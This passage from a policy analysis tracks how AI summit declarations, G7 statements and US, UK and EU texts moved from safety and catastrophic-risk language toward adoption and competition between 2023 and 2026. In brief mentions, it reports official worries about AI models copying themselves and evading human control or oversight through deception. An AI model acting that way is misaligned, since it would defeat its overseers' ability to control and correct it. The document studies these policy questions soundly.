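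The New Delhi declaration names no threat that AI might pose to anyone. Bologa is right that it never uses "risk" or "safety", and it doesn't use "harm" or "misuse" either. The closest it comes to naming a drawback is mentioning AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources. It uses "voluntary" ten times, and its signatories "take note of" six charters, platforms and handbooks. It uses "committed" only once, about shared aspirations for realising the benefits of AI.

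### A promise with a deadline

The Seoul ministers' promise on thresholds had a deadline, so it can show whether governments dropped a commitment, which word counts can't do.

A threshold here is the point at which a frontier model would pose a severe risk if nothing were done to reduce it. The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify these thresholds and define the capabilities that could take a model past them, such as meaningful help with a biological weapon. They wrote of "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. No government promised to adopt a threshold or to stop a model that crossed one. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, described the plan more boldly in the press release, as countries collaborating "to set thresholds where risks become severe".

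The ministers also expected the Paris summit to bring the final version of the international scientific report on AI safety and companies' frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu, had agreed in Seoul to publish these frameworks by then. According to a UK Government press release, each framework would state which severe risks the company considered intolerable. In the most extreme cases, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

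Scientists and companies mostly delivered what was expected of them. Yoshua Bengio's team released the report about a week before the Paris summit. Many of the companies had kept their promise by then, according to Caroli, and the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined the commitments by 7 February 2025. The 27 governments, including France, the host, had set the Paris summit as their own deadline, but its statement contains no proposal, new deadline or explanation. The word "threshold" appears in neither that statement nor the New Delhi declaration. Officials may have continued the work somewhere less public, such as the network of safety institutes, so these omissions do not prove that they abandoned it.

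The French organisers also seem to have wanted little attention for the companies' work on safety frameworks, and the companies probably needed little persuading. The summit programme left out any follow-up on the frameworks, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. In an earlier commentary, RUSI described presentations on the frameworks taking place away from the summit venue. Caroli adds that none of the companies presented a framework at the event and that they used the stage to show new products.

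### A correction or a failure

Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats in digital policy, called the Paris summit a success in a comparison, republished by eTrade for all, of the summit declarations. It said Bletchley had concentrated on speculative long-term risks and Paris returned the discussion to jobs, innovation and the public good. Diplo also argued that the Paris statement still covered risk but shifted the focus to nearer dangers. Its best example is the phrase "avoiding market concentration", which refers to the fear that a few companies will control AI. None of the earlier summit texts mentions market concentration.

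A text can drop catastrophic risk and still treat AI as a source of problems. Someone coding the Paris statement only for frontier risks would miss its concern about monopolies, consumers and workers. Yet the statement does not seem to express present-day concerns much more strongly than the earlier ones did. Market concentration gets three words, inside a priority about making innovation thrive. On jobs, participants recognised a need for more knowledge and for a network of observatories to supply it. Consumer protection is one item in a long list of subjects for "global reflection".

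The Paris statement also dropped some older concerns about present harm. The Bletchley governments had said that fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection needed attention, and had worried about deceptive content. Only deceptive content has a clear successor in the Paris statement, as the risk to information integrity. The words "bias" and "privacy" do not occur in it. Energy was not an entirely new subject either, although the statement describes the Paris discussion of it as the first at a summit. Ministers at Seoul had already encouraged developers to consider their energy use and companies to adopt low-power chips. Paris therefore seems to have moved away from most kinds of risk and added a few new subjects, rather than shifting from distant risks to present ones.

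The Paris statement "noted" the companies' safety commitments, as had the leaders who met in Seoul on the day the companies made them. Diplo reads the word as diplomatic language that stops just short of ignoring the commitments, which is a fair description, but the wording was not new in Paris. The surrounding text did change. At Seoul, a page of ministerial agreement on severe risks accompanied the note, and in Paris almost nothing comparable did.

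Critics had attacked the statement before anyone signed it. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, printed a draft dated 30 January 2025 that is almost identical to the final version. Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group ControlAI, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, said it contained little except platitudes, and nothing concrete about technical research or government testing. Another expert, unnamed in the article, wanted governments to say they would prepare for companies building AGI within a few years. Transformer also pointed out that the statement omitted the Seoul thresholds.

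Miotti campaigns against the dangers he accuses governments of neglecting, so his disappointment is to be expected. His complaint is also about action, and Bletchley and Seoul were not especially strong on that, since neither summit bound a government to do anything about a dangerous model. The critics and Diplo agree on what the text says but disagree about whether the catastrophic risks are real enough to belong in it, a question that can't be settled by counting words. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, took a position between them. He called the planned observatory on AI's energy use an important step forward and asked for stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

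### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign in Paris

The two governments that had done most to focus the early summits on safety did not sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. Britain objected publicly that the text did too little. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times, which Caroli quotes, that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

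Washington gave no comparable official explanation for its refusal. Caroli writes only that the United States "reportedly" disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, so it seems to have objected to what the text included. Diplo similarly guesses that the new administration found the focus on the public good and a larger role for the United Nations too left-wing. Bologa says both governments thought the statement would slow innovation and did too little on security, without distinguishing their objections. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, which defended light regulation, fits the reported American position.

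The Times report that the Americans wanted no reference to existential risk is compatible with this, but it may explain little about the text. The leaked draft already had no such reference on 30 January, ten days after Trump took office. Either the Americans got their way very quickly, or they objected to wording that the French had no strong wish to include. The second is plausible, since Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

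The United States and Britain both signed in New Delhi a year later, and comparing that declaration with the Paris statement is a rough test of their reasons for not signing in Paris. The New Delhi declaration does not use the words "inclusive", "diversity", "gender" or "sustainable", and it does not mention the United Nations. It twice refers to respecting national sovereignty or national laws, and it repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary. This wording comes close to removing every reported American objection. The comparison gives less support to the British objection, because Britain accepted the declaration even though it does not address national security and says even less about governance than the Paris statement did.

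Britain may have lowered its expectations by then, or judged that the declaration had too little substance to be worth disputing. It may also have declined to sign in Paris partly to avoid standing apart from Washington. Before the summit, Bradley had recommended that Britain "strongly consider also declining" if the Americans refused. No public evidence shows that ministers followed this reasoning. But the absence of British and American signatures in Paris should not be taken as evidence that both governments opposed safety or that both supported it.

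### How much the host decides

The host chooses a summit's name, programme and guests, and usually has the strongest influence over the first draft. The name changed from AI Safety Summit to AI Seoul Summit, then to AI Action Summit and AI Impact Summit. These name changes mattered far less than the agendas behind them. They had little direct effect on the counts because each text from Bletchley to Paris uses the Bletchley summit's name, or the plural "Safety Summits", only once.

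Britain convened the Bletchley summit to find next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, recounts that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023. They discussed how severe existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead a summit, which Sunak announced the following month. Some Conservatives opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without it would mean much less. Despite Sunak's concern about extreme risk, the strongest term the countries agreed on was "catastrophic". The surviving documents don't show whether Britain ever proposed "existential".

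Emmanuel Macron broadened the Paris summit's programme beyond safety. According to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, trust in AI became one of five themes, alongside jobs, AI for the public good, culture and innovation, and global governance of AI. Macron also used the summit to attract investment, and France announced commitments of more than €109 billion. Caroli notes that Bletchley had been limited to 100 people from about 30 countries, whereas more than 1,000 from over 100 countries came to Paris, which made agreement harder. India was the first host in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, and it shifted the focus to development and access. That is an obvious priority for a country whose people and firms have less computing power than America's, and it need not imply any view about whether frontier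 models are dangerous.

The order of events suggests that the change of host mattered at least as much to the shift in language between Seoul and Paris as Trump, who took office three weeks before the French summit. The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 already refers to the next meeting as the "AI Action Summit", so France had dropped "safety" from the name while Joe Biden was still president. Britain had co-chaired Seoul with South Korea. Paris was the first summit in the series that Britain did not help to run, and also the first whose statement lacks the word "frontier". Trump's election may have encouraged the French to go further than they had planned, but one text per summit is too little evidence to separate the two influences.

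Changes in who signed do not fully explain the change in language. Eighteen countries and the European Union signed all four texts, counting the ministerial statement for Seoul. The countries include France, Germany, India, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Kenya. They accepted "catastrophic" in 2023 and a text without "risk" in 2026, although several had a different head of government by then. China's absence from the Seoul list may matter. It signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but not at Seoul, where it attended and took part in the discussions, according to the British press release. The Seoul statement, which has the plainest language about machines evading human oversight, therefore did not need China's approval. Whether China would have objected is unknown.

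For most of the 18, a signature is poor evidence of whether the government was worried about frontier AI. A worried government gains little by refusing a harmless declaration on skills and computing access, and it may lose the host's goodwill. A government that was not worried likewise had little to lose by signing at Bletchley. The texts are better evidence about the hosts and about what no important participant was prepared to fight for. By 2026 no country, including Britain, which had started the series, was willing to withhold its signature for the sake of the word "risk".

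Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028, according to Bologa. If the Swiss put frontier risk back on the programme and "risk" and "safety" return to the declaration with largely the same signatories, that would be good evidence that the hosts drove much of the decline. If the declaration still omits those words despite the change in programme, the explanation will have to lie with the governments that sign it.

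## Was 2023 an exception in the statements of the G7, NATO and the UN?

The summit series began in 2023, so it cannot show whether that year's language was unusual. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, allows a comparison with earlier years because its ministers have issued statements on AI since 2016.

For the G7, 2023 was an exception. Before ChatGPT, its members wrote mostly about growth and jobs. In October 2023 they listed several severe risks, and by 2025 their leaders no longer mentioned them. But the leaders also said less about safety, bias and misuse in 2025 than in 2018, so they did not simply return to their earlier position. There is much less evidence on NATO and the United Nations.

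### The G7 before ChatGPT

According to Kraus, the term "artificial intelligence" entered G7 documents in a 1982 address by the French president François Mitterrand, then almost disappeared until 2016. In April of that year, information technology ministers met in Takamatsu, Japan. The G7's 2016 declaration mentions AI once in its 34 paragraphs, in a list of technologies to encourage that also includes 5G and robotics.

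Some people expressed more concern around the time of the meeting. Two weeks before it, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported that Japan would propose common international rules for AI research, and that a growing number of people wanted to prevent AI programs from "running out of control and harming humans". An account by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications mentions a proposal to analyse the social and economic influence of AI networks. The ministers left both the rules and the concern about control out of their declaration, so the fact that it does not mention loss of control does not show that nobody had raised the subject.

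In Turin a year later, ministers predicted "immense benefits" from AI in the G7's 2017 annex on the subject. They listed safety among the topics under discussion but did not use the word "risk". Innovation ministers in Montreal were somewhat more cautious in March 2018. In an annex to the G7's *Chairs' Summary* (2018), they supported efforts to prevent misuse that could cause harm, although they focused mainly on growth, adoption and inclusivity. G7 leaders adopted the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that June.

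The new hand counts below follow the same rules as the counts for the summit texts. They include the annex to the 2025 statement and the code's 11 numbered actions. The rates in brackets are approximate for texts whose length is approximate.

| | Turin annex | Montreal statement | Charlevoix vision | Hiroshima code | Statement on AI for Prosperity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2017 | March 2018 | June 2018 | October 2023 | June 2025 |
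| Length in words | about 400 | about 1,300 | 659 | about 2,250 | 1,804 |
| Safe, safety | 1 (2.5) | 4 (3.1) | 3 (4.6) | 15 (6.7) | 1 (0.6) |
| Risk | 0 | 1 (0.8) | 2 (3.0) | 49 (21.8) | 1 (0.6) |
| Adoption | 0 | 5 (3.8) | 3 (4.6) | 1 (0.4) | 21 (11.6) |
| Competitiveness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (2.2) |
| Catastrophic-risk language | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The length of the 2025 statement comes from *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025), a paper from a University of Toronto group that tracks G7 promises. Kirton found that G7 leaders made 24 commitments on AI in 2018 but only two in the next four years combined. The baseline for leaders' statements before ChatGPT is therefore mostly a single document, which is weak evidence for a long cycle.

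### What the G7 wrote in 2023

At Hiroshima in May 2023, G7 leaders asked their ministers to start talks on generative AI. That September, G7 digital ministers (2023) endorsed an OECD review of the technology's risks, challenges and opportunities. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the leaders welcomed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

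The code is voluntary. Developers who follow it should test their models before and during deployment, and pay attention to a list of risks that includes bias and disinformation. The most severe are:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for groups other than states
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
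- models "making copies of themselves" or training other models
- an event that sets off a chain reaction, with effects on up to "an entire city"

The G7 did not explain why self-replicating models are dangerous. One reason is that a model able to copy itself to other computers might keep running after its developer switched off the original. This item comes closest to loss of control, but the code does not use that phrase or the words "catastrophic", "existential" or "extinction". A count of those words would therefore put the code on the same level as the Turin annex, which mentions no danger at all. The G7 gave a size only for the harm from a chain reaction, and a disaster across a city is still far smaller than extinction.

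Governments promised little about these dangers. The organisations "commit to devote attention" to the risks, and only "as appropriate". The governments "call on" the organisations to follow the code, and "call on" is level 3 on the scale of verbs. The governments themselves commit only to developing proposals for monitoring whether companies comply.

The high rate for "risk", above Bletchley's 15.9, also calls for some caution, because 11 of the 49 uses are in one action about risk-management policies, where the drafters could hardly have avoided the word. The G7's 2023 leaders' statement welcoming the code mentions AI's opportunities before the need to manage its risks.

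The code is also not fully independent evidence that all seven governments were worried. Kraus reports that Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI under Biden, said it was "built heavily upon" voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House. Much of the specific wording may therefore reflect what Washington and the companies had already accepted.

A few weeks later, in the second week of December 2023, the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 members founded in 2020 to support responsible AI, held a ministerial summit of 29 nations in New Delhi. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, judged its declaration more "pro-innovation" than Bletchley's. The language sounded to him more balanced between innovation and safety, which suggested that some compromise on safety might be necessary. The ministers still listed "safe" first among the qualities they wanted AI to have, and their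 opening paragraph includes privacy and security as well as "fostering innovation".

Deepak P.'s comparison is one reader's judgement, not a word count. It comes from an article criticising the whole idea of AI safety, which he thinks lets companies ignore discrimination and other structural harms. If he is right, official statements emphasised innovation alongside the Bletchley language from the start. India hosted both the meeting he compares with Bletchley and the 2026 summit, so the host's priorities may have shaped both declarations.

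### From Apulia to Kananaskis

When Italy hosted the G7 in 2024, the leaders still wrote about risk, but in more general terms. Kirton lists 25 commitments on AI from their summit in Apulia, including managing AI's risks, taking a "risk-based approach" and deepening cooperation between the members' AI institutes. Others concern decent work, skills and help for small firms. None of the 25 mentions weapons, cyberattacks or self-replicating models, although the leaders did promise to support the Hiroshima code, which covers all three, and to build on the Seoul summit. Their own promises no longer mentioned these specific dangers five months before the 2024 US election.

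Kraus reported that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7's Statement on AI for Prosperity, from the 2025 summit at Kananaskis in Canada, and the full text, including its annex, confirms this. "Safe" appears once, in the title of a 2024 action plan. The only use of "risk" is in the phrase "risks of disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", a concern of developing countries that is at least partly about missing out on AI.

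"Adoption" appears 21 times, or 23 counting section headings. The leaders wanted public services and small businesses to use more AI, and they launched a roadmap for this. They also used "competitiveness" four times, mostly about small firms, though one use also covered countries. Such language is easier for the G7 than for the AI summits because China is not a G7 member.

The leaders acknowledged that AI could cause harm. They discussed pressure on electricity grids, job security and privacy, and referred four times to "negative externalities", an economist's term for costs that fall on other people. Two of these references are about energy, and the other two do not specify a harm, so it is unclear whether the leaders meant fraud, pollution or biological weapons.

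### Did the G7 return to its earlier optimism?

Kraus describes the G7's tone as tracing "a full circle", from early enthusiasm through growing concern about safety and back to prosperity. The fairest test of this is to compare the leaders' AI statements from Charlevoix and Kananaskis, because both were separate statements issued when Canada was the host and Donald Trump was the US president.

The leaders' use of "risk" is the strongest support for Kraus. Both uses at Charlevoix refer to people "at risk" of being left behind or left out, and the only use in 2025 is similar. The leaders did not apply the word to anything an AI system might do in either year. They also promoted adoption both times. They mentioned it at 2.6 times the rate in 2025, but the rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.8 to 8.6, which is too wide to establish an increase.

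The G7 leaders' use of safety language did not return to its 2018 level in 2025. The leaders at Charlevoix in 2018 mentioned safety three times in 659 words, and those at Kananaskis in 2025 did not mention it in 1,804. If three uses fell at random across the two texts, all of them would land in the shorter one about once in 52 tries. However, this result depends on very few words. Counting the "safe" in the plan's title gives Kananaskis one use, and the interval for the ratio of the two rates, 0.9 to 79, then just includes 1, or no change.

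Other wording also suggests that by 2025 the G7 leaders' attention to ordinary harms had fallen below its 2018 level, not just returned to it. At Charlevoix in 2018, they named bias, liability and "potential misuse" as issues for industry to address, but none of these terms appears in the 2025 statement. Uses of "privacy" fell from five to one. In 2025 the leaders twice promised AI that "promotes our national security", a phrase absent in 2018.

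Kirton reached a similar conclusion by counting commitments instead of words. By his count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments in 2018 (88 per cent) dealt with risks, compared with 8 of the 47 in the 2025 statement (17 per cent). His categories probably exaggerate the fall. To reach 21, he must have included several promises on training or on involving women in AI, yet he did not count a similar 2025 promise to encourage girls to study science and technology. On a narrower reading, 6 of the 12 numbered points at Charlevoix in 2018 mention privacy, security, safety, bias or misuse. Half is still well above 17 per cent, although the numbered points are not the same unit as Kirton's commitments.

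Work on the Hiroshima code also continued after the leaders' tone changed. In July 2024 the OECD opened a consultation on applying it (Digital Policy Alert, *Opened consultation on the application of Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*). By June 2025 the OECD was implementing a framework for companies to report on how they follow the code, and the leaders at Kananaskis promised to publicise it. But they gave it a different purpose, placing the promise in a section on unlocking opportunity, where trust matters because it can "provide assurance to customers".

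Other risk work went on outside the G7 process. Kraus mentions a memorandum between the Canadian and British AI institutes, joint testing by several institutes and a first dialogue on AI between Britain and China. He considers such examples "increasingly the exception", but they show that officials can continue technical work that their leaders no longer advertise, so leaders' statements are an incomplete record of what governments are doing.

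The leaders' attention did affect which tasks had deadlines. At Kananaskis, they told ministers to deliver a plan on AI and energy by the end of the year. Ministers produced one in Toronto at the end of October, with 21 commitments by Kirton's count. The follow-up to Kananaskis in the G7 industry and digital ministers' 2025 declaration concerns ways to expand the use of AI in government.

### NATO and the UN

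NATO, the Western military alliance, revised its AI strategy in 2024 and included a section on the risks of misuse. Kraus quotes the strategy's call for the alliance to "remain a proponent of responsible use behaviours" and influence international standards. In the same month, NATO planned a Rapid Adoption Action Plan for new technologies. The plan's summary, published at NATO's 2025 summit, sets a target of adopting a technology within 24 months of identifying a need. It also describes a need to "win the technology adoption race".

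That is open competition language in a joint official text, but it is weaker evidence that NATO stopped worrying about AI. A strategy and a procurement plan have different purposes, and the plan covers emerging technologies in general. In the plan, NATO accepts "some acquisition and procedural risks" as part of rapid adoption, which most naturally means wasted money or shortened procedures. Kraus infers a greater tolerance of technological risks, including those from AI. He may be right, but the quoted words do not show this. NATO had also decided to prepare the plan in the same month it revised the strategy, so it was pursuing caution and speed together. All of Kraus's NATO examples date from 2023 or later, so they cannot show whether that year was unusual.

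In March 2024, 193 nations, including China, supported the UN General Assembly's first major resolution on AI, which the Biden administration had introduced. As at Bletchley, such broad support is poor evidence of how worried any one government was. The resolution also came more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it provides no earlier baseline.

By August 2025, the UN was working to set up an independent scientific panel on AI, which Kraus counts among the continuing efforts to build agreement on both risks and opportunities. That year, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the UN's telecommunication agency, wrote about AI detecting diseases earlier and strengthening water and food security, in a passage that Kirton quotes. The panel and the article can't be combined into a trend, because one official's article does not represent the UN and a panel's creation is a different kind of evidence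 from a resolution's wording. The panel does show that at least one international body was adding to its work on AI risk in 2025, while the G7's leaders were writing about adoption.

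## How did national strategies and executive orders change?

National texts can change quickly because they need no other country's agreement, and in the United States they did. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that placed legal duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Less than fifteen months later Donald Trump revoked the order, ending those duties, and then made global dominance the aim of policy. Concern about weapons and cyberattacks remained as a matter of national security. Neither president used a word from the catastrophic-risk list, so counting those words does not show this change.

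Britain moved in the same direction, but less sharply. The European Union added language about competition without replacing its rules on risk. The limited evidence on China shows no decline in catastrophic-risk language.

### Biden's order and Trump's

Biden opened *Executive Order 14110* (2023) by writing that AI "holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". He placed "the highest urgency on governing the development and use of AI safely and responsibly". Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to CounselStack's annotated copy of the US Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*).

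Trump issued Executive Order 14179 three days later. In the Federal Register, he described its purpose as "clearing a path for the United States to act decisively to retain global leadership". He told officials to identify agency actions taken under Biden's order that hindered AI dominance, and to suspend, revise or rescind them.

The new hand counts below follow the same rules as those for the summit texts. They exclude names such as "AI Risk Management Framework". Rates per 1,000 words are in brackets, and figures marked "about" may be off by a few.

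| | Executive Order 14110 | Executive Order 14179 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 30 October 2023 | 23 January 2025 |
| Length in words | about 20,000 | 615 |
| Catastrophic-risk language | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier | 0 | 0 |
| Risk | about 85 (4.3) | 0 |
| Safe, safety | about 35 (1.8) | 0 |
| Competition language about countries | 7 (0.4) | 5 (8.1) |
| Competition language about firms | 12 (0.6) | 0 |

The zeros in the row for catastrophic-risk language are a floor effect. Biden's officials described severe dangers without using any of the listed words. They defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. They gave three examples:

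- making it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The last of these describes loss of control without using the term. Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training runs, who held the finished model and how they protected it. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. These included any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons and any tests for "self-replication or propagation". Until officials set a better threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if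 it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. The order uses "shall require", which is level 5 on the scale of verbs, while the Bletchley passage on "catastrophic" harm is at level 2. A word count would suggest that the Bletchley text expressed more alarm than Biden's order, although only the order obliged anyone to act.

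The absence of "risk" and "safety" from Trump's order is weaker evidence of a change in language than it seems, because the order is only 615 words long. At the rates in Biden's order, a text of that length would contain "risk" between two and three times on average. By chance, about one in 14 such texts would not contain "risk", and about one in three would not contain "safety".

The rise in competition language is much clearer. Words about American leadership, dominance or competitiveness were about 23 times as frequent in Trump's order as in Biden's, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 7 to 73. Part of that gap arises because most of Biden's order instructs agencies on subjects such as visas, patents and housing, where such words would not be expected. Comparing only the opening sections on purpose and policy, roughly 1,500 words in Biden's order and 132 in Trump's, reduces the ratio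 to between nine and ten. The difference is still statistically significant, with an interval of about 3 to 30.

The competition language also changed in meaning. Biden used "dominant" twice, both times about firms that might shut out their rivals, and when he wrote about competition among firms elsewhere, he mostly promised to keep markets open. In Trump's order, the goal is national "dominance". Biden also wanted the United States to lead, but he wrote that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes". He counted building safeguards and promoting them abroad as part of leadership, a condition that Trump did not add.

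### Leadership before Trump

American official statements used the language of competition before January 2025. Biden's 2023 order also called for a National Security Memorandum, a presidential instruction to the defence and intelligence agencies, to guide their "continued adoption" of AI and address how adversaries might use it against the United States. Biden signed the memorandum in October 2024. Its title begins with "Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" and mentions safety only in the last of its three parts.

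On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on data centres and their power supply. Its title also mentions advancing American leadership. Two titles are weak evidence, but they suggest that Biden's officials had become more willing to present AI as a contest by the end of his term. Trump's arrival explains the end of the legal duties much better than it explains the language about leadership.

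### What survived in the AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a better comparison for Biden's long 2023 order than Trump's short order is, since the plan and Biden's order both set out programmes of work for the whole government. The plan opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative "to achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The three officials who signed the introduction, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, wrote that "the AI race is America's to win". The words "race" and "win" do not appear in the 2023 order.

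On the day the plan appeared, Trump also signed an order on exporting American AI. According to an extract in the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), the country must lead in "general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities" and secure its "continued technological dominance". The word "frontier" is a poor guide to concern about frontier risk. Biden's officials never used it, writing "dual-use foundation model" instead, while Trump's officials used it for capabilities in which they wanted the country to lead. One heading listed by the White House is about ensuring that frontier AI "protects free speech and American values", which is a worry about political bias. A simple count would show attention to frontier AI rising between 2023 and 2025, which a reader might mistake for rising concern about its risks.

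Several of the 2023 concerns survived in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (copy in AGORA), which asks the government to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks and to invest in biosecurity. Both administrations addressed the misuse of synthetic DNA, one of the most plausible routes to a mass-casualty event. In 2023 Biden told agencies that fund biological research to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the 2025 plan contains a similar requirement.

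Research on control also survived, but for a different reason. The plan's headings include "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", where interpretability means working out what happens inside a model. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University think tank, reports that the plan justifies this research on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in high-stakes national-security work. In 2023, officials had worried that a model might deceive the people overseeing it. The same research could help with both problems, but officials who fund it to make systems predictable may stop once those systems are dependable enough for the armed forces.

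The plan did not restore the requirement in Biden's order that developers send their test results to the federal government. It mostly gives tasks to federal agencies, and AGORA classifies it as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. This shift is probably the largest practical change between the two texts, and searching for a list of words would not reveal it.

Trump's officials were most explicit about removing references to ordinary harms. Kraus notes that they recommended deleting references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Commerce Department's framework for managing AI risk. They also wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Biden's order had devoted whole sections to civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy. There is therefore more continuity between the two presidents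 on extreme risk than across everything Biden's officials meant by "safety".

### Britain's two papers

The British comparison is weaker because the government's two main papers had different purposes. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, including loss of control. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is about economic growth, and deals mainly with computing power, data and the wider use of AI. Risk words would be less common in the second paper even if officials' opinions had not changed.

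The choice of subject is itself some evidence of a change, since Conservative ministers asked in 2023 what could go wrong with AI and Labour ministers asked in 2025 how Britain could benefit from it. Kraus points out that the new government made time for the plan while continuing to delay AI legislation.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, was Rishi Sunak's representative in preparing the Bletchley summit and later wrote the 2025 plan for Keir Starmer's government. He also recommended that the government continue to support the AI Safety Institute. He could have done both jobs without changing his mind, so the difference between the two British papers shows a change in what ministers asked for and very little about what their advisers believed.

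### Two institutes with new names

A month later, after the Paris summit, Britain renamed the AI Safety Institute that Clifford wanted to support. It became the AI Security Institute and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", in the words Kraus quotes, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. Ministers gave it more work on crime instead, including a team on criminal misuse, and kept chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks among its main subjects.

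The renamed institute dropped ordinary harms and kept the severe ones, so a larger share of its stated remit now concerned large-scale danger. A count of the word "safety" would nonetheless record the change of name as a decline. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope in much the same way. It is unclear from the institute's new name how much work on accidents continued, because "security" suits intentional harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, better than accidents in which a system escapes its developers.

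The American institute changed more. The Biden administration had launched it in November 2023, and some months after the British renaming the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped "safety" and did not add "security". Kraus also quotes CAISI's new role in guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a task that has little to do with testing. An organisation founded to examine American companies' models thus also had to defend those companies abroad, which might make it less eager to publicise a result that foreign regulators could use.

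The administration still kept CAISI as the companies' contact for voluntary testing, with cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons as its priorities. Several of the national institutes were also testing models together in 2025. Both governments therefore kept staff whose job was to find dangerous capabilities in frontier models. This suggests that officials still thought those dangers were real. The evidence is stronger for Washington, because Trump's team was closing other programmes it disliked.

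### The European Union

The EU has the strongest rules on extreme risk among the governments compared here, and they took effect as references to such risk were disappearing from summit texts. Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it is among the most capable and could cause serious, widespread harm. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Developers must test such models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, a little over six months after Trump revoked the American ones.

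The European Commission's 2025 code of practice, which helps companies comply, has a chapter on safety and security and covers loss of control.

In April 2025 the Commission also published its AI Continent Action Plan, which aims to make Europe a leader in AI through large computing centres, better access to data and more skilled workers. Comparing the plan with the AI Act would repeat the problem with the British papers, since one is an investment programme and the other a law, and the Commission was pursuing both at once. There were also signs of retreat. Kraus reports that the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI harms in early 2025, and that Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act.

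European governments also used competition language before 2025. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. They argued in a joint paper, quoted by Kraus, that voluntary self-regulation would let European companies "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". All three governments signed the Bletchley Declaration that November. Eighteen months before the joint paper, France had proposed extending the law to such models. Kraus links France's reversal to the rise of Mistral, a French AI company that raised €105 million in June 2023.

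Golpayegani and colleagues are one of two teams that have studied EU texts with software. They found a move from ethics to enforcement, though this partly reflects their choice of documents. They also found that attention to risk and data protection remained steady from the expert advice of 2019 and 2020 to the law and guidelines of 2024 and 2025, while attention to AI's environmental impact and the future of work declined. This is some evidence against a general European retreat from discussing risk. But "risk" in EU law mostly means ordinary harm to health, safety or rights. The eight documents they studied also do not include the AI Continent Action Plan or any other recent strategy, so they could easily have missed a turn towards competitiveness.

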